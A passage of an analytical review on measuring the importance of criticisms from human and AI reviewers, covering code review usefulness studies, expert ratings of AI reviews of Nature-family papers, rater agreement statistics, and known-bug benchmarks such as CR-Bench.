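The last row comes from *Characterizing the Usefulness of Code Review Comments in Scientific Software*, in which Ahmed and Eisty (2026) ran a predictor over 164,708 comments on ten scientific programs. No person rated those comments, so the result has the same omissions as the earlier labels. The table is therefore not good evidence that scientific programmers write better reviews than Microsoft's. The same caution applies to the uptake rates that developers of AI reviewers now publish, since an uptake rate is only the share of comments after which the author changes the work.

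### How few comments concern defects

Comments counted as useful include nitpicks, so a usefulness rate doesn't show how many comments concern defects. At Microsoft, according to Czerwonka and colleagues, only about 15% of comments point to a possible defect, and fewer still to one that should block the change. At least half concern long-term maintainability. If the 15% figure also holds for the comments that Bosu and colleagues studied, 65.5% of which were useful, then at most 23% of the useful ones (15 out of 65.5) were about a real defect.

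Other projects look similar. Turzo and Bosu (2023), in *What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?*, sorted 2,500 comments from Nova, a large open-source project, into 18 categories. They report that 19% of the comments were functional, but the functional categories in their published breakdown, which omits one category, add up to only about 10%. A third of all comments were about documentation. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) cites Beller and colleagues' finding that 25% of review issues were functional and 75% concerned maintainability. But they classified the changes made during review and left out false alarms, so their 25% is not a share of all comments. Security comments are rarer still, at about 1% of comments according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024).

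Not every functional comment is material, and a maintainability comment can be very valuable if it stops a team from building on a design that it would have to replace a year later. These shares are therefore only a rough guide to how many comments matter, but they make it implausible that most of the comments authors act on are material.

Most of the review comments developers get are not the kind they most want. Turzo and Bosu surveyed 160 OpenDev developers, who rated comments about functional defects highest, at an average of 4.38 out of 5, and comments about visual matters such as blank lines lowest, at 2.92. The order is sensible, but the gap is small. If we used these ratings as severity weights, two comments about blank lines would outscore one about a functional defect.

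The ratings also show that a comment's category is a poor guide to its importance, since even a comment in an important category can be trivial. When the researchers asked about the categories in the abstract, logic errors ranked first. But when developers rated two real examples from each category, the examples about naming (3.75) scored slightly above those about logic errors (3.71). With so few examples, the developers may have seen minor logic errors and unusually bad names.

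### Whether expertise helps with serious flaws

Researchers often repeat the claim that inexperienced reviewers dwell on trivia. Kamalı and colleagues make it, and so do Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation*, where they trained a critic model to learn more from experienced reviewers' comments. The claim is plausible, but part of the support that Lin and colleagues cite is a survey of Mozilla developers, which can show what developers believe about inexperienced reviewers but not what those reviewers write.

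Turzo and Bosu came closer to testing the claim. They objected that classifying comments only as useful or useless treats a suggestion to rename a variable the same as the discovery of a critical defect. They therefore gave each useless comment a score of 0 and each useful one the average rating of the examples in its category. Reviewers who had contributed more code to the project scored higher. Experience with the particular file made no significant difference, contrary to the Microsoft result, and reviewers who had been on the project longer scored lower. The researchers attributed this to casual contributors who had joined years ago but written little code.

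Even this finer score mostly reflects whether the author accepted the comment. A useless comment scores 0, while useful ones score between 2.7 and 4.5, so moving from false alarms to nitpicks raises a reviewer's score much more than moving from nitpicks to serious bugs. The model also explained less than 3% of the variation in scores.

In a second analysis from the same study, Turzo and Bosu examined what made a comment more likely to belong to another group than to the functional one. Reviewers with more coding experience made fewer false alarms relative to functional comments, but they did not make fewer comments about documentation or refactoring, which includes naming and layout. This suggests that experience makes reviewers more accurate but no less concerned with small things. However, the data come from a single project and few of the comments were functional, so the analysis could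 have missed a modest effect.

Ahmed and Eisty describe the research on experience as conflicting, with two positive studies and a negative one from OpenDev. Separating the kinds of experience resolves part of the conflict. The OpenDev result was positive for experience writing code, neutral for familiarity with the file, and negative only for time since joining. The studies still disagree about familiarity with the file, perhaps because the two organisations work differently or because the researchers scored comments differently.

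#### Security defects that reviewers caught or missed

No study described here grades individual defects by severity and relates the grades to the reviewer's expertise. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) came closest in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, but they looked only at security defects, which tend to be serious. Using records from Google's operating system Chromium OS, they compared 516 reviews in which someone had caught a security defect with 374 in which reviewers had approved code containing one.

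Reviewers were more likely to catch the defect if they had done a larger share of the file's earlier reviews (an odds ratio of 1.83, where 1 means no effect). Those who had done more reviews overall were slightly less likely to catch it (0.99). Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may be tired or rushed, or that spotting security defects takes skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. Reviews with more comments on the file were also slightly less likely to have caught the defect (0.98). This may only mean that difficult code attracts discussion, but it doesn't support using the number of comments as a sign of a thorough review.

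How often reviewers caught a defect depended heavily on its type. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which anyone can recognise from a line or two. They caught only 9 of 81 failures to check input properly and 3 of 65 uses of a resource after the program had released it. To see defects like these, a reviewer has to run the code or understand how distant parts of it fit together, which may be why knowing the file helps.

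The researchers collected the two groups of defects differently, which weakens the comparison. They found the caught defects by searching review comments for words such as "overflow", and the missed ones in a list of security bugs that developers later fixed. The missed defects were therefore real enough to need fixing, whereas some of the caught ones may never have caused trouble, so the groups may differ in severity as well as in who reviewed the code. Because the groups were collected separately, we also can't use them to estimate what share of all security defects reviewers catch.

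Studies of bugs in general also find that reviewers who know the code do better. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites findings that more defects turn up after release when reviewers have less reviewing experience or know the project less well. Older research by Porter and colleagues, summarised in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), identified reviewers' expertise as the best predictor of how many defects they found. Changes to the review procedure made almost no difference.

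Experts still miss many bugs. In *Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015), Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues traced bug fixes at Mozilla back to the changes that had introduced the faulty lines, and concluded that 54% of reviewed changes had introduced a bug. The tracing is imperfect, since 9% of the flagged changes they checked by hand affected only formatting, comments or blank lines. But even a much lower figure would mean that reviewers often approve faulty code. A usefulness rate doesn't capture these misses, because it covers only the comments reviewers made.

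Reviewers' focus may matter as much as their knowledge. In *Less is More* (2022), an experiment rather than a study of records, developers reviewed code that contained a vulnerability. The odds of finding it were eight times higher for those told to look for security issues. One participant without that instruction said afterwards that they had been concentrating on structure and readability.

### The case for small comments

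Small comments can still be useful. The Microsoft developers told Bosu and colleagues that fixing nitpicks might not be essential but helped keep a project maintainable. New team members valued advice on coding conventions and on which existing tools to use. In the OpenDev survey, 28% of developers mentioned maintainability when asked what makes a review useful, and 25% mentioned sharing knowledge.

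Measuring only the author's time undervalues comments that make code easier to read. Suppose a confusing function name slows each reader by 2 minutes, and the author needs 5 minutes to check and apply a better one. The author loses time on the change, but if twenty colleagues later read the function, it saves them 40 minutes in total.

Questions can also be valuable, although they rarely lead to a change. The Microsoft developers did not find them useful, but the OpenDev developers rated them 3.99 out of 5, above comments on documentation. Turzo and Bosu point out that a question can reveal that the code is unclear.

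The argument is weaker for comments that automated tools could make more easily. Lin and colleagues report that developers at Samsung saw no use in reviewers raising visual issues that automated checking tools can find. Minor comments also take up attention that reviewers could give to important ones. Turzo and Bosu found that reviewers made many more remarks about documentation, relative to functional comments, on files full of explanatory notes. They suggest that reviewers make such remarks because doing so takes less effort than finding bugs. Czerwonka and colleagues report that Microsoft's developers already spend about six hours a week on reviews.

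Human reviewers also learn from reviewing. Bosu and colleagues advise teams to keep inviting inexperienced reviewers, alongside one or two experienced ones, even though most of a newcomer's comments aren't useful. An author who answers a newcomer's questions gets a better reviewer a few reviews later. An AI critic that starts afresh each time also takes up the author's time, but is no better informed at the next review.

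## Expert ratings of single criticisms

To find out which criticisms matter, researchers have to ask people who know the subject to judge them one at a time, which is slow. Code review records show only which comments authors acted on. The largest study of expert judgments, by Kim and colleagues, used *Nature*-family papers and found that the correct criticisms from AI reviewers were more significant, on average, than those from each paper's best human reviewer. But the researchers had told the AI reviewers to report only major issues, which may explain the whole difference, and the experts often disagreed about what was significant.

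### How the scientists rated criticisms

Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists in the physical, biological and health sciences, 23 of them faculty members, and gave each of them papers from their own subfield. Together they spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. The human criticisms came from the first round of official reviews, which the journals had published. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro in December 2025. Each model could read the manuscript, its supplementary files and its code, run programs and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so the models couldn't look up the published paper or its reviews.

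Rating a criticism took up to three steps. The scientist first judged whether its main point was correct and clearly stated, and had to answer no if in any doubt. If the criticism was correct, the scientist graded its significance. "Significant" (2 points) meant insightful and helpful for improving the paper. "Marginally significant" (1 point) covered points such as typos, which are worth keeping in a review but don't directly help to improve the paper. "Not significant" (0 points) meant that the reviewer would have done better to leave the point out. Finally, if the criticism was at least marginally significant, the scientist judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

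A criticism can be significant in this sense without being material. For example, a suggested extra analysis may well improve a paper without any chance of changing its main result. The ratings are therefore better evidence of whether a criticism is worth having than of whether a decision depends on it.

After rating the criticisms, each scientist picked the paper's best and worst human reviewers overall. The top-rated human is therefore whichever of up to three official reviewers that scientist judged best, which is a demanding standard for an AI reviewer. The scientists could tell which criticisms came from AI because these followed a fixed layout of a claim, quotations and comments. Knowing this may have biased their ratings in either direction, and the layout itself probably raised the AI reviewers' ratings for evidence.

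### Better criticisms, but fewer of them

The averages below give each paper equal weight. The last column is the share of criticisms that were correct, fully significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
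| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

Between 14% and 18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms failed the correctness test, compared with 8% of the top-rated human's. When the AI reviewers were right, however, their criticisms were more significant. GPT-5.2's advantage in significance and evidence outweighed its disadvantage in correctness, and its lead over the top-rated human on all three tests combined is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The other two models had smaller leads, which could easily be due to chance. All three models clearly beat the lowest-rated human on significance and on the combined measure, but the differences in correctness were too small to be sure of.

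The scientists were less impressed by the AI reviews as a whole. When Kim and colleagues asked them which AI reviews matched or exceeded the best human review in overall quality, they named GPT-5.2's review 48.6% of the time and those of the other two models just over 30% of the time. So GPT-5.2 fell short of the best human reviewer just over half the time, even though its typical criticism was better.

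The likely reason is that the human reviewers wrote more. Dividing the study's published totals by the number of ratings gives the contents of an average review:

| Reviewer | Significant | Marginally significant | Not significant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 5.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Lowest-rated human | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
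| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The top-rated human made more than twice as many significant criticisms as any AI reviewer, and nearly four times as many minor ones. Even the lowest-rated human made as many significant criticisms as the AI reviewers did, but mixed them with five others that were minor or wrong. An author with months to revise would probably prefer the top-rated human's longer list, while an editor with an hour might prefer GPT-5.2's shorter one.

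### How much the five-item limit explains

Kim and colleagues told each AI reviewer to list at most five criticisms, from most to least significant, and to include only issues that meaningfully affected the paper. The AI reviewers could return an empty list if they found no such issues, but they always wrote at least two criticisms and averaged 4.2. The human reviewers averaged 8.8, but they had no limit and their task was different, since a journal reviewer may reasonably mention typos.

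The researchers argue, unconvincingly, that the limit set a stricter bar for the AI reviewers and that averaging within each paper removed the imbalance. Averaging stops long reviews from dominating the results, but only one side had picked out its best points, and dropping the weakest comments raises anyone's average.

If every correct criticism counts equally, those of the top-rated human reviewers average 1.38 for significance and GPT-5.2's average 1.60. By a rough calculation, removing only the human criticisms that the scientists graded "not significant", about one and a half per review, raises the human average to 1.63. The instruction to leave out minor issues could therefore account for the entire gap. This estimate is an upper limit, because real reviewers given that instruction would keep some trivial criticisms and drop some good ones.

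Other evidence on the effect of length is mixed. Among the lowest-rated human reviewers, longer reviews contained more trivia. The average significance of their criticisms was 1.30 when each paper counted equally but 1.06 when each criticism did, which can happen only if the longer reviews scored worse. The two averages were almost the same for the top-rated human reviewers, so a good reviewer can apparently write a long review without padding it.

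Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark, PeerReview Bench, in which a model judge replaces the scientists. When they raised the limit from five criticisms to fifteen, the newer model GPT-5.4 wrote 7.4 per paper instead of 3.6, and the share that passed all three tests stayed at about 95%. This suggests that asking only for significant issues mattered more than the limit of five. But Claude Opus 4.7 did worse in OpenAIReview, a system with no limit, where it wrote 18.6 criticisms per paper and 58% passed. In the researchers' own system, it wrote 4.7 per paper and 71% passed. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the missing limit may not be the cause.

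The model judge is also too lenient with OpenAI's models to show whether their extra criticisms are worse, since it passes nearly everything they produce. It passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, whereas the scientists had passed 60%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53% and 50%. The benchmark used newly generated reviews of 78 papers, so the numbers should not match exactly, but that would not easily explain a gap of 29 points for one model and 3 for the other.

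It is therefore unclear whether AI reviewers have a better sense of what matters than the best human reviewers. To find out, researchers would have to give both the same instruction, for example by asking human reviewers to rank their comments and then comparing the top five. The study does show that a model told to raise only a few important concerns can choose them reasonably well, which is useful because an author can't easily make the same selection from a long list.

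### Minor issues presented as major ones

Kim and colleagues report that AI reviewers raise more significant criticisms, but also that one of their main weaknesses is being overly critical and inflating minor issues. Both can be true, because a reviewer can raise a larger share of important points and still exaggerate the rest. Every item in an AI review was supposed to be a major issue, but the scientists graded 34% of the correct ones as marginally significant or less. The figure for the top-rated human reviewers was 47%, but nobody had asked them to report only major issues.

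The ratings also didn't cover exaggeration directly. The scientists judged whether a criticism addressed something significant, but they weren't asked whether the reviewer had overstated it. They raised this in optional written comments instead. The researchers sorted 260 comments about the AI reviewers' weaknesses into 16 types, and the two most common types both concern importance. In 54 comments, the scientists complained that the AI reviewer did not know the norms of the field, and in another 46, that it had made harsh, irrelevant or unrealistic demands. Because commenting was optional, these counts reflect what the scientists chose to mention rather than how often each problem occurred.

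In one example of the first type, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper because the authors had not published enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because teams at the CERN laboratory keep such material internally and nobody expects them to publish it. The same criticism might have been important in another field.

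However, ignoring a field's norms is not always a mistake. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an agricultural ecology paper for basing global projections on models whose main variables explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in biodiversity. The expert replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" and called 36% impressive. That may be so for ecology, but it doesn't make a projected species loss of up to 89% any more certain, and the expert didn't address the 5%. Even if the field usually accepts such models, the criticism may matter a good deal to someone who wants to use the projections and needs to know how far to trust them.

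The second type of complaint combines two problems. Sometimes the AI reviewer misjudged importance by asking for more than the paper's claims required. GPT-5.2 said a study of bacterial communities needed another experiment, which would have roughly doubled the laboratory work, to support a universal claim that the expert did not think the authors had made. In other cases, the authors couldn't do what the reviewer wanted. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out that a brain-imaging paper used data from healthy people to explain abnormalities in patients. The expert called this accurate but not constructive, since the authors could not realistically fix it by changing their data. They could, however, state their conclusion more cautiously. The flaw would count as major under Zhang and colleagues' consequence test if it limits what the paper can claim, whether or not anyone can remove it.

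The next most common complaint, with 37 comments, was that the AI reviewer called something missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized an air-quality study for ignoring a known bias in its climate models, although the manuscript described a procedure to correct for it. This is mainly an error of correctness, but careless reading can also distort judgments of importance. GPT-5.2 objected that the software in a genetics paper had not been tested independently of the data used to train it. The expert considered the point valid but "somewhat offset" by tests on other organisms elsewhere in the paper. How serious a gap is depends on the rest of the paper, so a reviewer who loses track of part of a long paper will tend to overrate its gaps.

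Another 24 comments described reviews as vague or wordy, with no clear recommendation. In the 132 comments about strengths, the scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and methods (45 comments) and for reading the submitted code (28). When reviewing a paper about simulating electrons with neural networks, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the code and found that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had run. The expert was impressed and admitted to rarely checking code because it takes so long. AI reviewers may find important problems by doing laborious checks that human reviewers skip.

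### Criticisms that no human reviewer made

Many evaluations score an AI reviewer by how many of its criticisms also appear in human reviews. This wrongly treats the other criticisms as worthless. Kim and colleagues estimate that 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, about the same share as for the rest. They rated 58% of the correct ones significant, compared with 64% of the correct criticisms that a human had also raised. Agreement with a human reviewer is therefore only a weak sign that a criticism matters.

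A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of all the human criticisms, but 36% of those that had passed all three tests. So the AI reviewers were more likely to repeat a human reviewer's good points than the weaker ones, as we would expect if they can tell the difference.

The results for code are less encouraging, though they come from a much older model. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) tested ChatGPT (GPT-4 Turbo) on 179 pull requests from open-source projects. Human reviewers had left 447 comments suggesting improvements. ChatGPT made the same suggestion for only 10% of these, or 23% if similar but vaguer comments count. Of ChatGPT's 1,290 comments, 1,189 matched no human comment.

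Two of the researchers then examined 292 of the unmatched comments. They had planned to sort them into "meaningful" and "not meaningful", but after the first 30 they found that this didn't work. Some comments were not wrong but so general that nobody could act on them, and others required knowledge of the project that the researchers lacked. They added categories for both. Leaving aside 23 comments that they could not judge, the results were:

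| Category | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 115 | 43% |
| Not meaningful | 68 | 25% |
| Generic | 86 | 32% |

Generic comments were requests for the author to double-check the change, questions about whether other changes were needed, or descriptions of what the author had done. A typical one described a new warning message as "sensible" and explained its benefits. The researchers expect such comments to burden developers. A correctness test would rarely catch them because they assert little that could be false.

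"Meaningful" is also a generous label, since it required only that the problem was really in the code and that the human reviewers had missed it. One such comment identified a real bug in which the program shortened a list of failed website domains and then saved it over the list of renewed ones. Another suggested recording more detail when an error occurs. Both count as meaningful, but only the first is clearly material. The 43% is therefore better read as the share of comments that were correct and specific, and the share that mattered must be lower.

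ChatGPT did worse when given more information. In a second test, Crupi and colleagues supplied all the changed files and as many related ones as would fit. ChatGPT then approved 56% of the pull requests without comment, up from 4%, although human reviewers had found something to improve in every one. The comments it did make were also worse, with only 31% meaningful and 48% not meaningful. Newer models handle long inputs better, so this may no longer hold, but the result suggests that context alone may not be enough for a critic to judge importance well.

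The figures for papers and for code are not directly comparable. The models were about two generations apart, and Crupi and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list any issue it saw, whereas the AI paper reviewers were told to report only significant ones. The difference in instructions alone could explain much of the difference in quality.

### Why topic is a weak stand-in for importance

Expert ratings are expensive, so some researchers instead compare the topics that human and AI reviewers write about. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. They sorted each weakness in the human and AI reviews under novelty, technical quality, significance, clarity, reproducibility or "other". For nearly all the models, clarity made up a smaller share of criticisms than it did for human reviewers.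 The difference was 15 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 20 points for GPT-5-mini. Reproducibility made up a larger share for several models, by 13 points for GPT-4.1-mini.

Criticisms about reproducibility are not necessarily more substantive than criticisms about clarity. A paper can be so unclear that nobody can tell what the authors did, while a complaint about reproducibility may concern one unreported setting that hardly affects the results. The particle-physics criticism was also about reproducibility, and the expert called it irrelevant. The figures are also shares of a fixed total, so if a model's critiques contain less about clarity, they will appear to stress other topics even if they contain no more about those topics than human critiques do.

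In the ratings of *Nature*-family papers, 83% of the human criticisms concerned a part of the paper that at least one of the three AI reviewers also criticised, but only 46% were criticisms that an AI reviewer also made. Kim and colleagues illustrate the difference with two reviewers who both object to a figure, one because the error bars are missing and the other because the colours are hard to read. A count by topic could treat these as agreement, although missing error bars may hide that a result is too uncertain to support the conclusion.

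Comments on serious topics can also be empty. The most common subject of ChatGPT's unmatched code comments was "bugs, robustness, and error handling", which came up in 70% of the pull requests. This category might include the bug with the two domain lists, but it also included advice to verify that a database clean-up always runs, without any indication that it doesn't. If developers rewarded a critic for writing about bugs, they would probably get more unsupported comments like the one about the clean-up.

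In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) offer a better substitute, measuring how close an error is to the main claims of the paper that contains it. They first tried inserting errors by having a model contradict randomly chosen sentences. Some of these errors contradicted a claim in the abstract and others a minor implementation detail, and the researchers did not want to weight them equally. They therefore had another model map each paper, linking its claims to the evidence and methods behind them. An error in a main claim has a distance of 0, and each link away from the nearest main claim adds 1. They consider errors at greater distances less severe.

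This comes closer to the consequence test than a topic label does, because it accounts for what depends on the faulty statement. Two errors in the methods can have quite different distances. But an error many links away from the main claim can still invalidate it, for example if the authors accidentally let test data into the training set during an early processing step. Teo and colleagues support their measure with the finding that review systems detect fewer of the distant errors, but this could have another explanation. Authors usually repeat their main claims several times, so an error in one of them will conflict with more of the text, which could make it easier to detect.

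### Whether experts agree on what matters

All of these ratings assume that importance is something competent judges can recognise. If they can't, a score for importance mostly reflects who did the scoring. Among the scientists, as noted earlier, agreement on significance looks much worse than agreement on correctness by some statistics but not by others. The published figures show why, because they imply very different levels of chance agreement:

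| | Correctness | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Possible grades | 2 | 3 |
| Observed agreement | 85.8% | 59.9% |
| Chance agreement under Cohen's kappa | 80% | 42% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Chance agreement under Gwet's AC1 | 21% | 28% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Most of the scientists' agreement on correctness counts as chance under kappa but not under AC1, which is based on the assumptions that raters guess only on hard cases and that lopsided grades are a sign that such cases are few. The two coefficients are much closer on significance, where the grades were more evenly spread. So we can be fairly confident that agreement on significance was only modest, but less confident that it was worse than agreement on correctness.

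For the AI criticisms alone, both coefficients show more agreement on correctness than on significance. Kappa was 0.47 for correctness and 0.22 for significance, and AC1 was 0.84 and 0.45. The discrepancy in the combined figures comes from the human criticisms, where kappa for correctness was 0.12. In evaluating AI reviewers, then, significance seems harder to judge than correctness.

The scientists had no training or practice session, so some of them may have used the word "significant" differently, and shared worked examples might have raised agreement. But the study compared two scientists' significance ratings only when both had called the criticism correct. This may have inflated agreement by excluding criticisms whose correctness was in dispute, which may well have been the hardest to grade.

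This kind of disagreement distorts averages less than single ratings. Over hundreds of criticisms, harsh and lenient ratings should partly cancel out, so the comparison between GPT-5.2 and the human reviewers can still be valid. But only 27 of the 82 papers had a second rater, so each criticism's grade on the other 55 reflects one person's opinion.

#### Agreement among developers and among model judges

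Software developers disagree about importance as well. For *CR-Bench-v2*, a benchmark of code reviewers built on known bugs, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had two engineers and a technical director label 60 AI review comments as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. Any two of them gave the same label to between 48% and 75% of the comments, depending on the pair. All three and a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed on only 28%.

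One comment shows why this is difficult. The AI reviewer warned that some new code would crash on versions of Python older than 2.7. Whether that is a serious defect or noise depends on which versions the project supports, and the comment included that condition. The benchmark's published example labels the comment noise, but a developer who didn't know the project could reasonably have called it a valid suggestion.

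Model judges differ even more, mainly because some are far more lenient than others. Pereira and colleagues had three models label the same comments written by GPT-5-mini. DeepSeek V4 Flash labeled 41.7% of them useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 78.5% and GPT-5.4 97.5%. The judges' results were much closer on whether the comments had identified the known bug, ranging from 28% to 37%. The judges also ranked the review systems by usefulness in nearly the same order. A usefulness rate from a single model judge is therefore weak evidence of how useful a system's comments are, but it can help compare two systems if the same judge rates both.

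Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same significance grade as a human expert 56.7% of the time, almost as often as a second expert did (59.9%). This is weak evidence that a model can replace experts, because experts often disagree with each other and the model could still have a consistent bias. The model judge in PeerReview Bench ranked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro in the same order as scientists had, but its ratings put them 36 percentage points apart, compared with 10 in the scientists' ratings.

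Judges can still disagree about importance when it is precisely defined. Zhang and colleagues gave their model judges explicit criteria for a major concern, yet the judges agreed less on materiality than on validity. A third judge had to decide 30.3% of the items, even though all three judges came from the same family of models, which if anything should have made them agree more. The researchers checked how far the disputes affected their main result, a reduction in overcritique, and found that 75% of the reduction came from items on which the first two judges had agreed about materiality. Other evaluators could easily run the same check.

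Raters can agree much more often when the question is easier. Bosu's team at Microsoft reached an agreement of 0.947 when they sorted code review comments into useful and not useful, but they counted nitpicks as useful, so they never had to decide whether a comment mattered. To measure importance, it is more useful to ask raters about it directly, even if their answers are noisy, provided that several people rate each criticism and the evaluator reports how often they disagreed.

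## Tests with flaws known in advance

Expert ratings show whether a review's criticisms are worth having, but not whether the reviewer missed a more serious problem. To check this, researchers give the reviewer work they know has a serious flaw and see whether the review identifies it. They judge how much the flaw matters once, when they choose it, instead of judging the importance of every comment. On CR-Bench, a test of this kind built from real software bugs, the best AI reviewers found about a third of the known bugs. A commercial reviewer found 8%, although 78% of its comments counted as useful.

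### Errors planted for human reviewers

Medical journals tested human reviewers this way long before AI reviewers existed. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent all three to every reviewer. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Some reviewers received face-to-face or self-taught training during the trial, but it made little difference. Results varied widely between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, so many reviewers probably found at most one major error.

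Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection named it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. These figures don't show whether spotting this fatal error led reviewers to recommend rejection, or whether reviewers who had already decided to reject the paper wrote down more reasons.

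Reviewers may also notice more than they report. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, described a similar test in which none of 300 reviewers reported more than five of eight planted errors. One of those reviewers replied in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had told the journal the paper had a number of fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. They had listed three of the flaws and offered to write more. An error count would give this review at most 3 out of 8, yet it gave the editors all they needed for their decision. When any one of several flaws is enough to reject a paper, it is more informative to check whether the review named at least one of them.

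Planted errors are also somewhat artificial, because they reflect what the researchers think a mistake looks like. The bugs that OpenAI's contractors inserted to train CriticGPT have the same weakness. The alternative is to use mistakes that people made by accident and discovered later.

### Real bugs traced to the change that caused them

Pereira and colleagues built CR-Bench (published in March 2026, revised in November) from SWE-Bench, a collection of problems reported in open-source Python projects, each paired with the code change that fixed it. AI developers normally use SWE-Bench to test whether a model can write the fix, but CR-Bench tests whether a reviewer could have kept the bug out.

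Pereira and colleagues trace each bug to its origin by running "git blame" on the lines that the fix changed. This command shows which earlier edit last touched each line, and they then look up the pull request that contained the edit. They drop the bug if the lines lead to several pull requests or to none. They also ask the model Claude Opus 4.5 whether a more careful review might have prevented the problem, and drop the bug if the answer is no. These filters cut SWE-Bench from 2,294 problems to 584, and cut a smaller set of 500 problems that people had checked to 174. All the published results come from these 174 "verified" problems, of which 63 concern the web framework Django.

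In one item, a reviewer has to notice that a Django function cut a web address in the wrong place. Web pages write some characters as codes, such as "&lt;" for "<". The function calculated where to cut after converting these codes back to single characters, but then cut the longer coded form at that position, which left stray letters after the link.

The human reviewers of these pull requests missed or let through every one of these bugs, which is why they had to be fixed later. The reviewers weren't careless, as the average pull request in the verified set had attracted about 36 comments. An AI reviewer that finds a third of these bugs is finding ones that got past people, so this figure can't be compared with the 30% of planted errors that the *BMJ* reviewers found.

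Some of the bugs may have been impossible to spot. The model that filters them receives the problem report and the fix, but not the original pull request. Its instructions also define a preventable problem as incorrect behaviour introduced by an earlier change, which covers almost any bug. The filter is probably better at separating bugs from feature requests than at separating bugs a reviewer could have spotted from those they couldn't. As in the Mozilla study, the tracing can identify an edit that didn't cause the bug. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody ever noticed, which may be the hardest to find.

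Claude also labels each bug's severity as high, medium or low, using the problem report and the fix. High means that core functions break or the program becomes unusable in common situations. Medium means a partial malfunction, and low covers cosmetic problems, rare cases and failures that affect only tests. Of the 174 bugs, 56 are high, 105 medium and 13 low. Pereira and colleagues warn that mistakes in these labels carry over into any results broken down by severity.

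#### What the AI reviewers found

Once a model judge has classed each comment as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion or noise, Pereira and colleagues calculate two rates:

*known-defect detection rate = items where at least one comment names the known bug ÷ all items*

*usefulness rate = (hits + valid suggestions) ÷ all comments*

Critic A from the earlier example would score 1 on the first measure for finding the serious bug, while critics B and C would score 0. The table gives the November results, averaged over three model judges. In self-revision, also known as Reflexion, the model writes a review and then has to look for what it missed.

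| Reviewer | Known bugs found | Comments classed as useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.2, self-revision | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, self-revision | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, one pass | 14.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, self-revision | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, one pass | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, self-revision | 13.4% | 61.2% |
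| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

Even the best reviewers wrote many comments for each bug they found. GPT-5.2 with self-revision wrote about 1,600 comments on the 174 pull requests and caught roughly 57 of the known bugs, so a developer would have read about 28 comments for each bug it caught.

The two GPT-5 models did better on serious bugs. With self-revision, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the medium ones, and GPT-5-mini found 48.8% and 26.0%. The other two models showed no clear difference, and there were too few low-severity bugs for a fair comparison. Weighting bugs by severity hardly changes the overall scores. On the scale that Kumar and colleagues used, which gives 2 points for a high-severity bug, 1 for a medium one and 0.5 for a low one, GPT-5.2's score rises from 33% to 36%.

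This doesn't show that the models concentrate on what matters, because serious bugs may be easier to see. A crash often comes from something visible in the code, such as a missing check. Pereira and colleagues required the reviewers they built to label every comment high, medium or low. Neither measure uses those labels, so a reviewer that found a serious bug and called it minor would get full credit.

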